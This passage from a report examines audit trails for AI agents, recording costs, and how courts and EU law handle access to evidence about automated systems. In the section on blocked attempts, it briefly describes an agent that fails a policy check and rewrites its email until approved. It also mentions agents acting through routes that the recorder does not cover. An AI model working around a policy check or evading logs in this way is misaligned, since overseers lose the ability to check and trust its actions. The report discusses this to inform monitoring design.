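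Another email went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the authorisation server has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, this email alone contradicts the claim. The chat confirmation isn't sufficient, because the policy requires a permission from the server. Even the full set of records can't show what the user understood or intended when they clicked.

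Two more emails can't be resolved. For one, the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage, so the permission that seems to be missing may have existed. The other appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's, even though the agent's log is signed and hash-chained and passes verification. The agent may have sent the email by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. To settle the second case, the gateway would have to record which program sent each email.

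The invoice firm could test a similar claim, that a person approves every payment to a new account. The bank statement would be the independent record, as long as the agent can pay only from the account it covers. Each approval would have to name the new account and the amount, and a system outside the agent's control would have to store it. Someone would then compare the bank's list of payments with the agent's.

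If the approval log is missing, the evidence cannot settle the dispute, so the party with the burden of proof loses. Putting that burden on the firm would give it a reason to pay for backups.

### What an entry should contain

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose eight fields for tracing an action from the model's proposal to its effects. The table applies them to the invoice payment, using invented details, and includes a row for identity and time. For each field, the last column lists someone who could confirm it from their own records.

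| Field | Entry for the payment | Possible confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and time | Agent, entry number, time and a reference that also goes to the bank | Bank |
| Proposed action | Pay 9,000 euros to the account ending in 72 | Model provider's copy of the reply |
| Rule checks | Spending limit passed, confirmation for new accounts switched off, settings version 12 | Holder of the checkpoint from the last settings change |
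| Human approval | None for this account | Separate approval system |
| Execution | The exact transfer order | Bank |
| Effect | Bank accepted the order | Bank |
| Sources | Hash values of the invoice and the supplier list | Supplier's copy of the invoice file |
| Software | Versions of the agent and payment tool | Developer's release records |
| Delegation | Bookkeeper's instruction to pay this week's invoices | Firm's login system |

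These fields help tell the firm's and the developer's explanations apart. If the invoice shows an account ending in 27 but the proposed action has 72, the software misread the invoice. If the invoice and the proposed action both have 27 but the transfer order has 72, the fault lies in the payment tool. If the invoice's hash differs from that of the supplier's own file, a fraudster may have altered the invoice in transit. The rule checks show whether the firm had switched off a step that would have caught the error.

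Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that leaving out one field can make a whole class of questions unanswerable, however many events the log contains. For example, Zhao and colleagues point out that the minimum audit fields in a September 2026 draft of an internet standard for agent identity include the requested action but not details such as its recipient. A log with only these fields could show that the agent ordered a transfer but not where the money went.

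An audit trail should also record blocked attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, fails a policy check, changes the text and gets approval on the second attempt. A record of only the final email would hide the possibility that the agent was working around the policy. The recording software in *Right to History* doesn't log actions that exceed an agent's permissions, so an investigator would miss such attempts.

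Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the one safety check that mattered. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 entries, 78 of them irrelevant, while a search of the structured log returned only the right one. They wrote both the incident and the searches, so structured logs could save much less work in a real investigation. The benefit would still go largely to the people who pay for proof, even though the deployer pays to fill in the fields.

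### What recording costs

Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a tool some of them helped build, adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive tool calls. Aegis intercepts each call, checks it against a policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record. That delay includes the policy check and a round trip to the checking service, so recording alone takes less time. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a logging tool for AI-assisted work, measures only the recording.

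| Source | Test | Typical time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Nian and colleagues | 1,000 tool calls, including the policy check | 8.3 milliseconds |
| *Right to History* | 200 actions of each type on a desktop computer, including storage | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 10,000 synthetic events per run, 30 runs on one computer | 0.048 milliseconds, against 0.020 for a plain log |
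| *AuditWeave* | 10,000 events on one processor core, best of repeated runs | 0.022 milliseconds, against 0.0002 for a list in memory |

The results differ mainly because the tests include different work. Hashing is very fast, while writing to storage and consulting a policy service take longer. Even 8.3 milliseconds is tiny next to the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. It would add up to about 28 minutes a year over the invoice agent's 200,000 steps.

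The trail also takes little storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system needed 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. At that rate, the invoice agent would produce about 102 megabytes a year, though scanned invoices would need far more. Adding an independent record roughly doubles the total. The one Dai and colleagues built had to hold 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checked, but it took up 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the system kept each version.

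Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of a checkpoint by measuring the computing work needed to store a root on a blockchain and multiplying it by assumed fees. One checkpoint would cost about 6.89 dollars on Ethereum and about 0.23 cents on a cheaper network built on top of it. If the invoice firm stored a checkpoint after each of its 10,000 payments, it would pay about 68,850 dollars a year on Ethereum or about 23 dollars on the cheaper network.

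These figures suggest that the illustrative 5 cents per action in the economic models was far too high for the computing involved. At half a cent, records would break even with one dispute per 212,000 actions instead of one per 21,200. But a firm also has to pay people to install the system, protect the keys, handle failures and compare the log with the bank statement. None of these tests measured the cost of that work, which could easily exceed the cost of computing for a small firm.

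### Objections to recording everything

Some people object that full logs are too expensive or invasive. Nian and colleagues agree that badly designed records can be both, but say firms can record selectively, redact or encrypt sensitive parts, and store hashed summaries. The measurements above largely resolve the concern about computing costs. Privacy is a harder problem, because the details that make a payment easy to investigate also reveal who paid whom and who approved it.

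Selective recording works best when the firm chooses what to record by risk. Brömme suggests immediate checkpoints for events such as approvals, outside tool calls and changes of permission, and periodic batches for routine messages. The firm has to write down the selection rule in advance. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether an entry is missing because the rule excluded it or because someone suppressed it.

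Hashing lets the firm keep the content private and give outsiders only the hash values. This protects a long contract well, but someone could uncover an account number by hashing every possible one and looking for a match. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing prevents this, as long as the firm keeps that value secret until it needs to prove what the content was.

Encryption allows more selective disclosure. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the rest. The protection is weaker if a court orders the firm to hand over the key for a whole batch, because that key unlocks every event in it.

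A firm can also limit how long it keeps the data by destroying the encryption keys, which makes the content unreadable but leaves the chain of hash values intact. *Right to History* proposes this but does not implement it, and Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that whether it satisfies data protection law depends on the circumstances. Destroying the keys also destroys evidence, and the remaining hash values are no use to a supplier who complains afterwards. A sensible retention period would depend on how long complaints usually take to arrive and on any statutory minimum.

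*AI Identity* describes a deeper conflict between investigation, which requires connecting events across agents and over time, and privacy, which requires making those connections difficult. This is a serious problem for anyone who monitors many agents, but in a dispute over one payment, the firm can avoid most of it by disclosing a few entries with their inclusion proofs.

### Blockchains and simpler witnesses

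A checkpoint needs a holder that the firm can't control, such as a public blockchain, a timestamping service, a public log, an auditor or the firm's bank.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue for using a blockchain when the parties have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. Anyone with the entry and its proof can check them against the public root, which remains available even if the firm goes out of business. The researchers concede that a timestamping service or public log may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have already agreed on an auditor. They did not build these alternatives, so their tests don't show how the costs compare.

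A simpler witness would probably be enough for the invoice firm. The supplier had no say in where the firm sent its checkpoints, but it has little reason to suspect a licensed timestamping service of helping the firm. European courts also presume that qualified timestamps are accurate. A blockchain seems more useful for disputes between companies in different countries that don't recognise a common provider.

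A human or institutional witness can also notice when checkpoints stop arriving. If an auditor expects one every hour and the firm sends none for a day, perhaps to leave time for editing the log, the auditor can ask why. A blockchain only stores what it receives, so someone still has to watch for gaps. But an auditor could lose the checkpoints or collude with the firm. Sending the same root to two unrelated witnesses would reduce this risk at little cost.

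Neither arrangement preserves the log itself. If the firm loses its files, the stored root shows that a log existed but can't restore it. A root also establishes only the latest time an entry could have been written. Brömme notes that when several agents send checkpoints at once, their order on a blockchain may reflect fees and delays instead of the order in which the agents acted. The firm's own software therefore has to number and link events as they happen.

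### What the prototypes leave unproved

The prototypes are good evidence that the techniques work and need little computing power, but much weaker evidence of how an audit would go in a real company. Nian and colleagues rely on their own tools and on open-source projects, and acknowledge that they have not completed an audit from start to finish. Zhao and colleagues built their email case for teaching and have not tested their method. Dai and colleagues tested coding tasks of at most seven minutes, under a single operator that they assumed to be honest.

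It is also uncertain how well these logs work at scale. *Right to History* measured inclusion proofs in logs of up to 10,000 entries, where a proof was 448 bytes and took about 19 milliseconds to produce. Its software reads the whole tree to build each proof, which made a test with 100,000 entries impractical. The 640 bytes for a million entries is a calculated figure, and the prototype would need a better design to produce such proofs quickly. *AI Identity* finds no baseline measurements of what verification costs across large numbers of agents, and no standard way to match the logs of different organisations.

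Completeness is the hardest property to guarantee. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the software that controls the agent's tools inside protected hardware, which could prove to an outsider that the deployer is running the published version. They have not built this. It would make it harder for a deployer to bypass the recorder, but an agent could still act through a route that the protected software doesn't control.

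### Dividing the work

The developer is best placed to build the fields, the chain and the tree into its product, because it can do so once for all its customers. It should also supply a free program that checks an entry and its proof, so a supplier doesn't have to hire an expert to do that check. If the developer hosts the model, it can keep its own copies of the model's replies for a limited time. It can recover these costs through its prices.

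The deployer has to do the work that depends on its own systems. It should route every payment through a component the agent can't bypass, keep the signing keys away from the agent, and store the content for as long as disputes are likely. It should also compare the log with the bank statement regularly, since it is the only party that routinely has both. It seems reasonable for the deployer to pay for this work and for the checkpoints, because it gains from using the agent and can limit how many actions need recording.

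The outside witness has a much smaller job. It stores roots with their arrival times, reports missing ones and tells anyone who asks whether a root is genuine. It needs no access to the firm's payments, which keeps the privacy risk and the price low. The deployer would pay the fee, so the witness should not depend on that one customer for its income. Auditors in other industries also face the problem of depending on one client.

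The supplier should then need only the relevant entries, their proofs and the matching checkpoints. Checking them would take a few minutes on an ordinary computer, and the supplier could spend its money on working out what the entries mean. But the firm still holds the entries, and the cryptography doesn't force it to hand them over.

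## What court cases show about access to evidence

If the firm withholds its agent's log, the supplier can sue and ask a court to order disclosure. US federal courts grant such requests only if the material is relevant to the claim and worth the burden of producing it. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) study how companies and public bodies resist these requests in disputes about automated systems.

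The paper examines 13 disputes or groups of disputes, over technology ranging from DNA software in criminal trials to ChatGPT. The researchers started with cases they knew, a law school casebook and news coverage, then followed citations and searched with AI research tools. Few lawsuits over recent AI have reached a final judgment, so they included older scoring and screening programs. This approach works well for finding out which arguments lawyers use, but it can't show how often those arguments succeed, because cases that reach a casebook or a newspaper are unusual.

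None of the 13 cases concerns an AI agent like the one that pays the firm's invoices. The closest involves MiDAS, a system Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS accused people of fraud, imposed penalties and began taking money from their wages with no human involvement. State auditors later reviewed more than 22,000 of its fraud findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud.

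### Reasons for refusing

A company can oppose disclosure by arguing that the claimant doesn't need the material, or that producing it would cost too much or expose secrets. The table gives examples from the cases Cen and colleagues discuss.

| Argument | Dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A general description is enough | Houston teachers challenged scores that could cost them their jobs | The court found the description inadequate but left the source code secret |
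| Existing tests are enough | A Wisconsin defendant challenged a risk score used at sentencing | The court accepted a New York study, though nobody had completed one for Wisconsin |
| A person made the decision | Visa applicants in Canada wanted to see what software had shown the officer | The court ordered nothing, and the government had already deleted the spreadsheets |
| The material is proprietary | Disabled people in Idaho challenged a program that cut their care budgets | The court ordered disclosure, including parts of a copyrighted questionnaire |
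| Disclosure would invade privacy | People whom MiDAS had accused wanted a list of about 44,000 others | The court ordered the agency to produce the list |
| Production would be too burdensome | Authors wanted the raw data behind some of Meta's training sets | The court refused, relying on Meta's own paper for the size of the data |

In the Canadian case, the government routinely deleted the spreadsheets every day. The judge doubted that this was best practice but did not order a change.

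Judges can question a claim that disclosure is too expensive. In one MiDAS lawsuit, the state's technology department estimated that compliance might cost more than 1 million dollars, and the unemployment agency estimated that legal review of contractors' emails alone would cost 1.5 million dollars. The agency also proposed to open claimants' files on screen, print every page and scan the printouts. Opposing lawyers argued that a single database query could export the same data. The judge couldn't settle the technical question without hearing from IT staff, but rejected cost as a reason to withhold the material. The judge also made the party that controlled the data propose how to search it.

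### Needing evidence to get evidence

A court will order disclosure of records only after the claimant explains why it needs them, but the facts that would justify the request are often in those records. Cen and colleagues call this problem the "privatization of proof".

In the current case *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's hiring software discriminates by race, age and disability. He applied for more than a hundred jobs through it. When his lawyers asked for data from bias evaluations, Workday replied that its tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed. The court accepted this answer, although Workday mentions statistical tests for bias in its fact sheet. The lawyers also asked for records of who had applied and who had advanced. Workday said these belonged to the employers, and the employers sent the lawyers back to Workday, whose servers held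 the records.

The supplier could get the same response if the developer hosts the agent's log and the firm nominally owns it. The developer and the firm could prevent this at almost no cost by stating in their contract which of them must answer outsiders' requests.

Claimants whose cases got further often had evidence from another source. Mobley's claim survived an early challenge partly because one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application. In the MiDAS litigation, a federal appeals court relied on the auditors' 93% figure, which no individual claimant could have produced.

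A claimant who obtains the records may still be unable to use them. Cen and colleagues list seven things that the company usually has much better access to than the claimant: the model, the data, internal documentation, logs of the system in use, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. The Houston teachers' expert saw far more of the source code than any teacher could, but couldn't reproduce the scores because each teacher's score depended on data about other teachers and their students.

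Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. To investigate a misdirected payment, for instance, the supplier would probably learn more from the log and the permission settings than from the model's weights. The developer could then protect the weights, its most valuable secret, without blocking the claim.

### The secret code of TrueAllele

TrueAllele calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Prosecutors use its results in court, but its maker, Cybergenetics, treats the source code as a trade secret. Cen and colleagues identified 24 criminal proceedings in which defendants sought the code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

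The legal standard for scientific evidence made little visible difference to whether courts ordered disclosure of the code. Courts applying the *Frye* standard, which asks whether scientists generally accept a method, ordered it in 1 of 13 cases. Courts applying *Daubert*, which also considers whether the method can be tested and how often it errs, did so in 1 of 4. There are too few cases for a firm comparison, but they offer little evidence that a stricter-sounding standard makes disclosure more likely.

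In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court overturned an order to disclose the code. It held that the defendant had not shown a specific need, since patents and articles already described the method and published studies had tested it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure under a confidentiality order. It noted that Cybergenetics or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies, and that the version used in the case was newer than any those studies had tested.

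The defendant in *Pickett* could also point to what an earlier code review had found. In 2016, after *Chubbs*, a federal court had ordered disclosure of the code for FST, another DNA program. A reviewer discovered that FST silently left out some of the DNA data, which could overstate the evidence against a defendant. Earlier validation studies had missed this. All three courts that ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code heard arguments of this kind, so one successful request helped later defendants who had paid nothing towards it.

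Access can also come with conditions that make it useless. Cybergenetics offered to let the defence experts in *Pickett* read the code at the prosecutor's office under video surveillance, taking only handwritten notes. The experts would also have had to accept an automatic penalty of $1 million and carry $3 million of insurance. The court found that these terms would make meaningful review impossible.

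Although the prosecution has to prove guilt in these cases, defendants still had to fight for the means to test its software. The subpostmasters in the Horizon case similarly needed fault records that they didn't hold. But the count may overstate the difficulty for someone like the supplier, because a few log entries about one payment are much less sensitive than a company's source code.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

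The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers later joined. They needed to search OpenAI's training data to establish whether it included their articles, and users' chats to establish how often ChatGPT reproduced those articles.

At first, the publishers did most of the work of searching the training data. They spent more than 150 hours on two virtual machines that OpenAI provided, then lost the programs and results stored on one of them in November 2024. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed how the machines had been used. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the file names and folders that made it useful. Even before the loss, the publishers had sent nearly 500 million requests for OpenAI to admit or deny facts, which OpenAI called unreasonable. Under the eventual compromise, the publishers supply web addresses and six-word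 sequences from their articles, and OpenAI searches for them. This moves much of the labour to the company that knows the data best, but the searches can miss articles that other sites have paraphrased.

The publishers learned in November 2024, almost a year after the first complaint, that OpenAI had not been preserving its chat logs for the case. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep all the logs it would otherwise delete, and the district judge upheld the order in June. That duty ended by agreement in September, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving those linked to web domains the publishers had identified. In December 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs.

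OpenAI objected that the preservation order made it break its promises to users and conflicted with privacy laws. The objection has merit because the order covered deleted chats from people uninvolved in the dispute. Anonymising the sample and limiting later preservation to certain domains reduced the intrusion, although a chat can identify its author even without a name. Cen and colleagues also note that OpenAI has used customers' chats to train its models, which weakens any claim that nobody else should see them.

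OpenAI has to pay for storing the logs and preparing the sample, while the publishers have to pay their own lawyers and experts. AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Times has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, including a separate case against Perplexity. In July 2026 the publishers asked the judge to make OpenAI reimburse their legal fees for obtaining withheld evidence. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they alleged that OpenAI had deleted logs and concealed for two years that it had tools for searching them. OpenAI called the allegations false and accused the publishers of invading users' privacy.

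OpenAI now relies on chat logs in its own defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes an October brief in which OpenAI reports that its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. A much smaller sample could easily have missed the problem, since at that rate a random sample of 100,000 chats would have only about a one-in-nine chance of containing even one such output. The figure comes from one side's expert and depends on what counts as verbatim. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November 2026.

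### Should the recipient have checked?

A company can also argue that the person who received a wrong answer should have checked it. Air Canada made this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt bought tickets after a death in the family, relying on the airline chatbot's reply that customers could claim a bereavement discount after buying. Another page on the website ruled out claims after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason for customers to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

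According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), the airline also argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument too. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation, so nobody needed access to the airline's systems to establish what the chatbot had written.

A regional court in Munich reached a similar conclusion about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results (LG München I, 2026). Its judgment of 28 May 2026 concerned summaries that linked two related publishers to subscription scams. The publishers supplied copies of the summaries and sworn statements that they had no connection to the dubious companies involved.

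Google argued that users knew AI answers could be wrong and could check the linked sources. According to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026), the court replied that the summaries were Google's own statements, complete in themselves and with no hint that they might be unreliable. It said Google could have compared them with the websites they were based on. The court also worried that the publishers would have no remedy if it accepted Google's argument, because those websites had not made the false claims.

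The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. It ordered Google to pay 80% of both the court costs and the publishers' legal fees, but awarded no damages because the publishers had asked only for an injunction. The ruling is an interim order, and Google said in June that it planned to appeal. A Berlin court ruled on AI search results days later, and the law firm SKW Schwarz notes that the two courts took different approaches to whether AI text is the provider's own statement.

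The argument for making the company check seems even stronger in the Munich case than in *Moffatt*. Moffatt could have opened another page, but the publishers depended on strangers to click through to the sources. Those strangers had little reason to do so because a false accusation would not hurt them.

The cost to Google could still be very high. Schneier estimates that AI Overviews produce 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on a 10% error rate. The estimate is probably too high because it assumes every Google search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of that would be far too many for people to review. Google would have to automate the checks or show fewer summaries.

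Both decisions concern text that the claimants could see and copy. The supplier never saw the agent's payment order, so a ruling that the supplier had no duty to check would not help it prove what the agent did.

### Two proposals for judges

European legislation gives courts explicit powers to order disclosure, while two American proposals would have judges adapt existing procedure. Cen and colleagues suggest a test with three steps:

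1. The judge asks whether the claimant needs more access to prove its case, and whether it could prove the case with the access that the company has. The request fails if either answer is no.
2. The judge compares the request with a baseline, which is the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the basis of its claim.
3. The company can offer an alternative, such as supervised testing, if it serves the claimant's purpose equally well.

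A request passes the second step if

benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access / risk of baseline access.

The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. The risk is the company's possible loss from disclosure, weighted by its likelihood. The baseline always passes, so a company could not use trade secrecy to refuse all access.

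However, a judge who relies on the ratio may reject access that is well worth granting. Suppose the log entries for the misdirected payment would save the supplier 4,000 euros and expose the firm to a risk of 100 euros, a ratio of 40. The supplier also wants the rest of the month's log, to check it against the bank's records for missing entries. The larger request has a benefit of 10,000 euros and a risk of 500, so its ratio is only 20 and it fails. Yet the extra entries would add 6,000 euros of benefit for 400 of risk. The judge could avoid this by comparing the added benefit with the added risk, but would still have to estimate both. That means deciding, at the first step, what the supplier could prove with records it has never seen.

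Hiller and Sewell (2025), in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, propose a rule that relies less on access to evidence. Courts would presume that an AI system malfunctioned if it is advanced, opaque and used to make consequential decisions about individuals, unless the developer or vendor rebuts the presumption. This would put the duty to explain a decision on those best able to explain it and give companies a reason to make their systems easier to examine.

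The most serious objection to a presumption against the company is that an opaque system may still be accurate. Under the Hay and Spier condition, the presumption makes economic sense if malfunctions are common or the company can cheaply disprove them. It would have suited MiDAS, which had a 93% error rate. But if only 1% of the disputed decisions were wrong, nearly every company that paid to rebut the presumption would be blameless. Some developers may also be unable to explain a particular output. They would have to rely on general accuracy tests, which raise the same concern about self-interested studies that the court had in *Pickett*. If a court rejected those tests, the presumption would amount to strict liability. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, doubts that courts that consider AI socially useful would impose strict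 liability on its makers under current law.

Courts might avoid some of these problems by drawing a narrower inference. Anat Lior, another law professor quoted by Axios, argues that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data. A court could draw a similar inference if an AI agent paid an account other than the one printed on a genuine invoice. That inference would establish that something went wrong, but not whether the developer or the firm was responsible.

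### Disputes that leave no record

Published decisions give a distorted picture of what proof costs. Cen and colleagues found that when courts compelled disclosure, the parties often settled if it revealed clear flaws in a system, so some of the most revealing evidence never appears in a judgment. Houston agreed to stop using unverifiable scores to dismiss teachers, and the case ended before any outsider had fully examined the software. Many orders about access are also in poorly indexed court files.

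Most people never get as far as a lawsuit. In a case over UnitedHealth's alleged use of an algorithm to deny care, the plaintiffs claim that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal a denial. Some of those who don't appeal presumably accept that the decision was right, but others may be too ill to fight it or may not know that software was involved.

The known costs also vary widely. Moffatt recovered 812 Canadian dollars with a screenshot, while the Times has spent more than 28 million US dollars. Neither case helps estimate the cost of proving a claim between these two, such as a business dispute over 9,000 euros. Better estimates would have to come from insurers' claim files, confidential settlements and surveys of people who decided not to sue.

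## How statutes divide recording and proof

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the argument over who had to produce the records began only after the claimant sued. A statute can settle this in advance by naming who must keep a record and who loses if nobody can prove what happened. The European Union covers recording in its AI Act and proof in its new product liability rules. The United States, Singapore and Australia have so far produced mostly bills, guidance and recommendations.

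### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 requires logs only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, grading exams and scoring people's credit. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. Software that pays a firm's invoices is in neither group, so these rules would not have required anyone to log the 9,000-euro payment.

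The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must cover events that help identify risks and major changes to the system, and events that the developer and deployer need to monitor it. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, pays to build this in.

Article 12 lists specific log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for faces in a crowd. Its logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. *Record-Keeping*, a set of compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP, presents a similar list as the minimum for automatic logging in general, but the Act sets that minimum only for remote biometric identification. The developer of a hiring agent has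 to work out for itself which events are relevant.

*Article 19*, activeMind.legal's reproduction of the Act's text, requires the developer to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer. If the hiring agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer will probably pay for most of the storage. Neither company has to collect what the other holds, so an investigator may need logs from both to explain a rejection. An applicant who first suspects discrimination eight months after being rejected may find that both companies have deleted their logs.

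None of these articles requires that a log reveal later edits, or that anyone test it for missing events or compare it with an independent record. Read literally, they would allow an ordinary text file that the deployer can rewrite. A regulator could argue that such a file lacks the appropriate level of traceability that Article 12 requires. The Act's cybersecurity rules are less help because they concern attacks by unauthorised outsiders, and the deployer is neither unauthorised nor an outsider.

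*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors companies usually log are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. A recruiter's click on "reject" in a hiring log, like a click on "approve" for a payment, would not prove that the person had really reviewed the case.

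Regulators can demand the logs. The Act gives the rejected applicant a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but no right to the logs. The applicant could use data protection law to ask for their personal data, which might include some log entries.

### Later dates and upstream suppliers

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the logging duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* shows the same dates. The regulation did not change the wording of the Act's Articles 12, 19 and 26, although the Commission may limit Articles 12 and 19 for some regulated products where other EU law protects people equally well.

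Most systems already on the market on those dates will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private firm could therefore launch a hiring agent in November 2027 and run it for years without the logs required of newer systems. Developers update agents often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

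The regulation also requires a developer that builds a high-risk agent on another company's model to agree in writing with that company on the information and technical access the developer will receive. Either company can now be fined for failing to do so. This could help with the joint products that Staufer and colleagues describe, where neither company sees the other's contribution.

A supplier can avoid some of this expense through its product's terms. Suppose the firm buys a general office agent and starts using it to rank applicants. The firm may then legally become the provider, with the duty to build proper logging. The supplier normally has to help, but not if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Without that help, the firm can be left with a duty that it lacks the technical knowledge to meet.

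### Disclosure and presumptions in product liability

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products even if no one proves they were careless, and it treats software as a product. Chambers, a legal publisher, notes that the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Many respondents to the EU's public consultation considered this burden an obstacle, according to the law firm CMS. Articles 9 and 10 of the directive are meant to reduce the burden.

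The directive would not help the unpaid supplier, because it does not cover a company's financial loss. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the directive covers injuries to people, damage to their property and the loss of data that they do not use for work.

Suppose instead that a retired man sells the firm a used desk and sends the invoice through an online folder that also contains his family photographs. The agent pays him correctly, then deletes everything in the folder. He spends 900 euros recovering the photographs and can claim that sum from the developer if the software was defective. The directive does not make the firm liable merely for using the software, though he might have a claim against the firm under national law.

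Article 9 lets him ask the court for the developer's evidence once he has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible. He might show that the photographs were there in the morning, that the firm's agent had access to the folder, and that they vanished a minute after the payment. The court can order only what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the effort is proportionate, the court can also require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which could move much of the cost of interpreting the log from him to the developer. The developer can also obtain evidence from him if it shows that the evidence is necessary for its defence.

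Article 10 then tells the court when to presume what he would otherwise have to prove.

| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | The deleted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect | The developer withholds its log |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | Helps only if such a rule covers the deletion |
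| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect | Software with the job of paying an invoice empties the folder |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link | Lost files are a typical result of faulty file handling |
| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both | The log shows the deletion but nobody can explain it |

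The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It might show that the man's storage service deleted the folder, or that the firm had told the agent to empty every folder after payment. In the second case, his complaint would be about the firm's instructions, not the software.

Article 9 covers evidence that the defendant has, so a developer that never kept a log may have nothing to withhold. But the missing log also makes proof harder, which helps the man rely on the last row of the table, though he would still have to show that a defect was likely. Under the directive's preamble, a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to establish that proof is excessively difficult. The directive handles poor record-keeping better than the American rule on lost evidence, which does not cover records that nobody created.

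The directive helps the man less when the deployer has the evidence. His claim is against the developer, but the firm that deployed the agent may hold the only record of its instructions and permissions. Article 9 obliges the firm to disclose evidence only if he can also sue it as a manufacturer, for example because it substantially modified the software. Otherwise, he would have to rely on national rules on evidence from third parties. Even with every presumption in his favour, a claim for 900 euros may not justify hiring a lawyer.

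Taylor Wessing, another law firm, points out that many member states have had very limited disclosure rules until now, so their judges will have little experience with disclosure. Mondaq reports that member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026 and that the new rules cover products placed on the market after that date. In a state that misses the deadline, the man could not rely on the directive itself against a private developer, but the court would have to interpret its existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allowed.

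### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive for claims that someone had been careless with an AI system. It would have covered claims against deployers as well as developers, for any kind of loss that national law recognises, including financial loss.

Under the proposal, a court could order the developer or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence if the claimant had a plausible case and had already made reasonable attempts to get the evidence. If the defendant disobeyed, the court would presume that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care. A court could also presume that a defendant's carelessness had influenced an AI's output if this was reasonably likely and the claimant proved both that the defendant was careless and that the output caused the damage.

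In the earlier example, a trader lost a bank loan because the firm's agent reported the wrong company as insolvent. If the firm had skipped a legally required check, the trader could have asked the court to presume that the missing check led to the false report. But reporting on a company's solvency is not a high-risk use, so the presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. For the same reason, the proposal would have given the trader no right to the firm's records, and proving carelessness would have been as hard as before.

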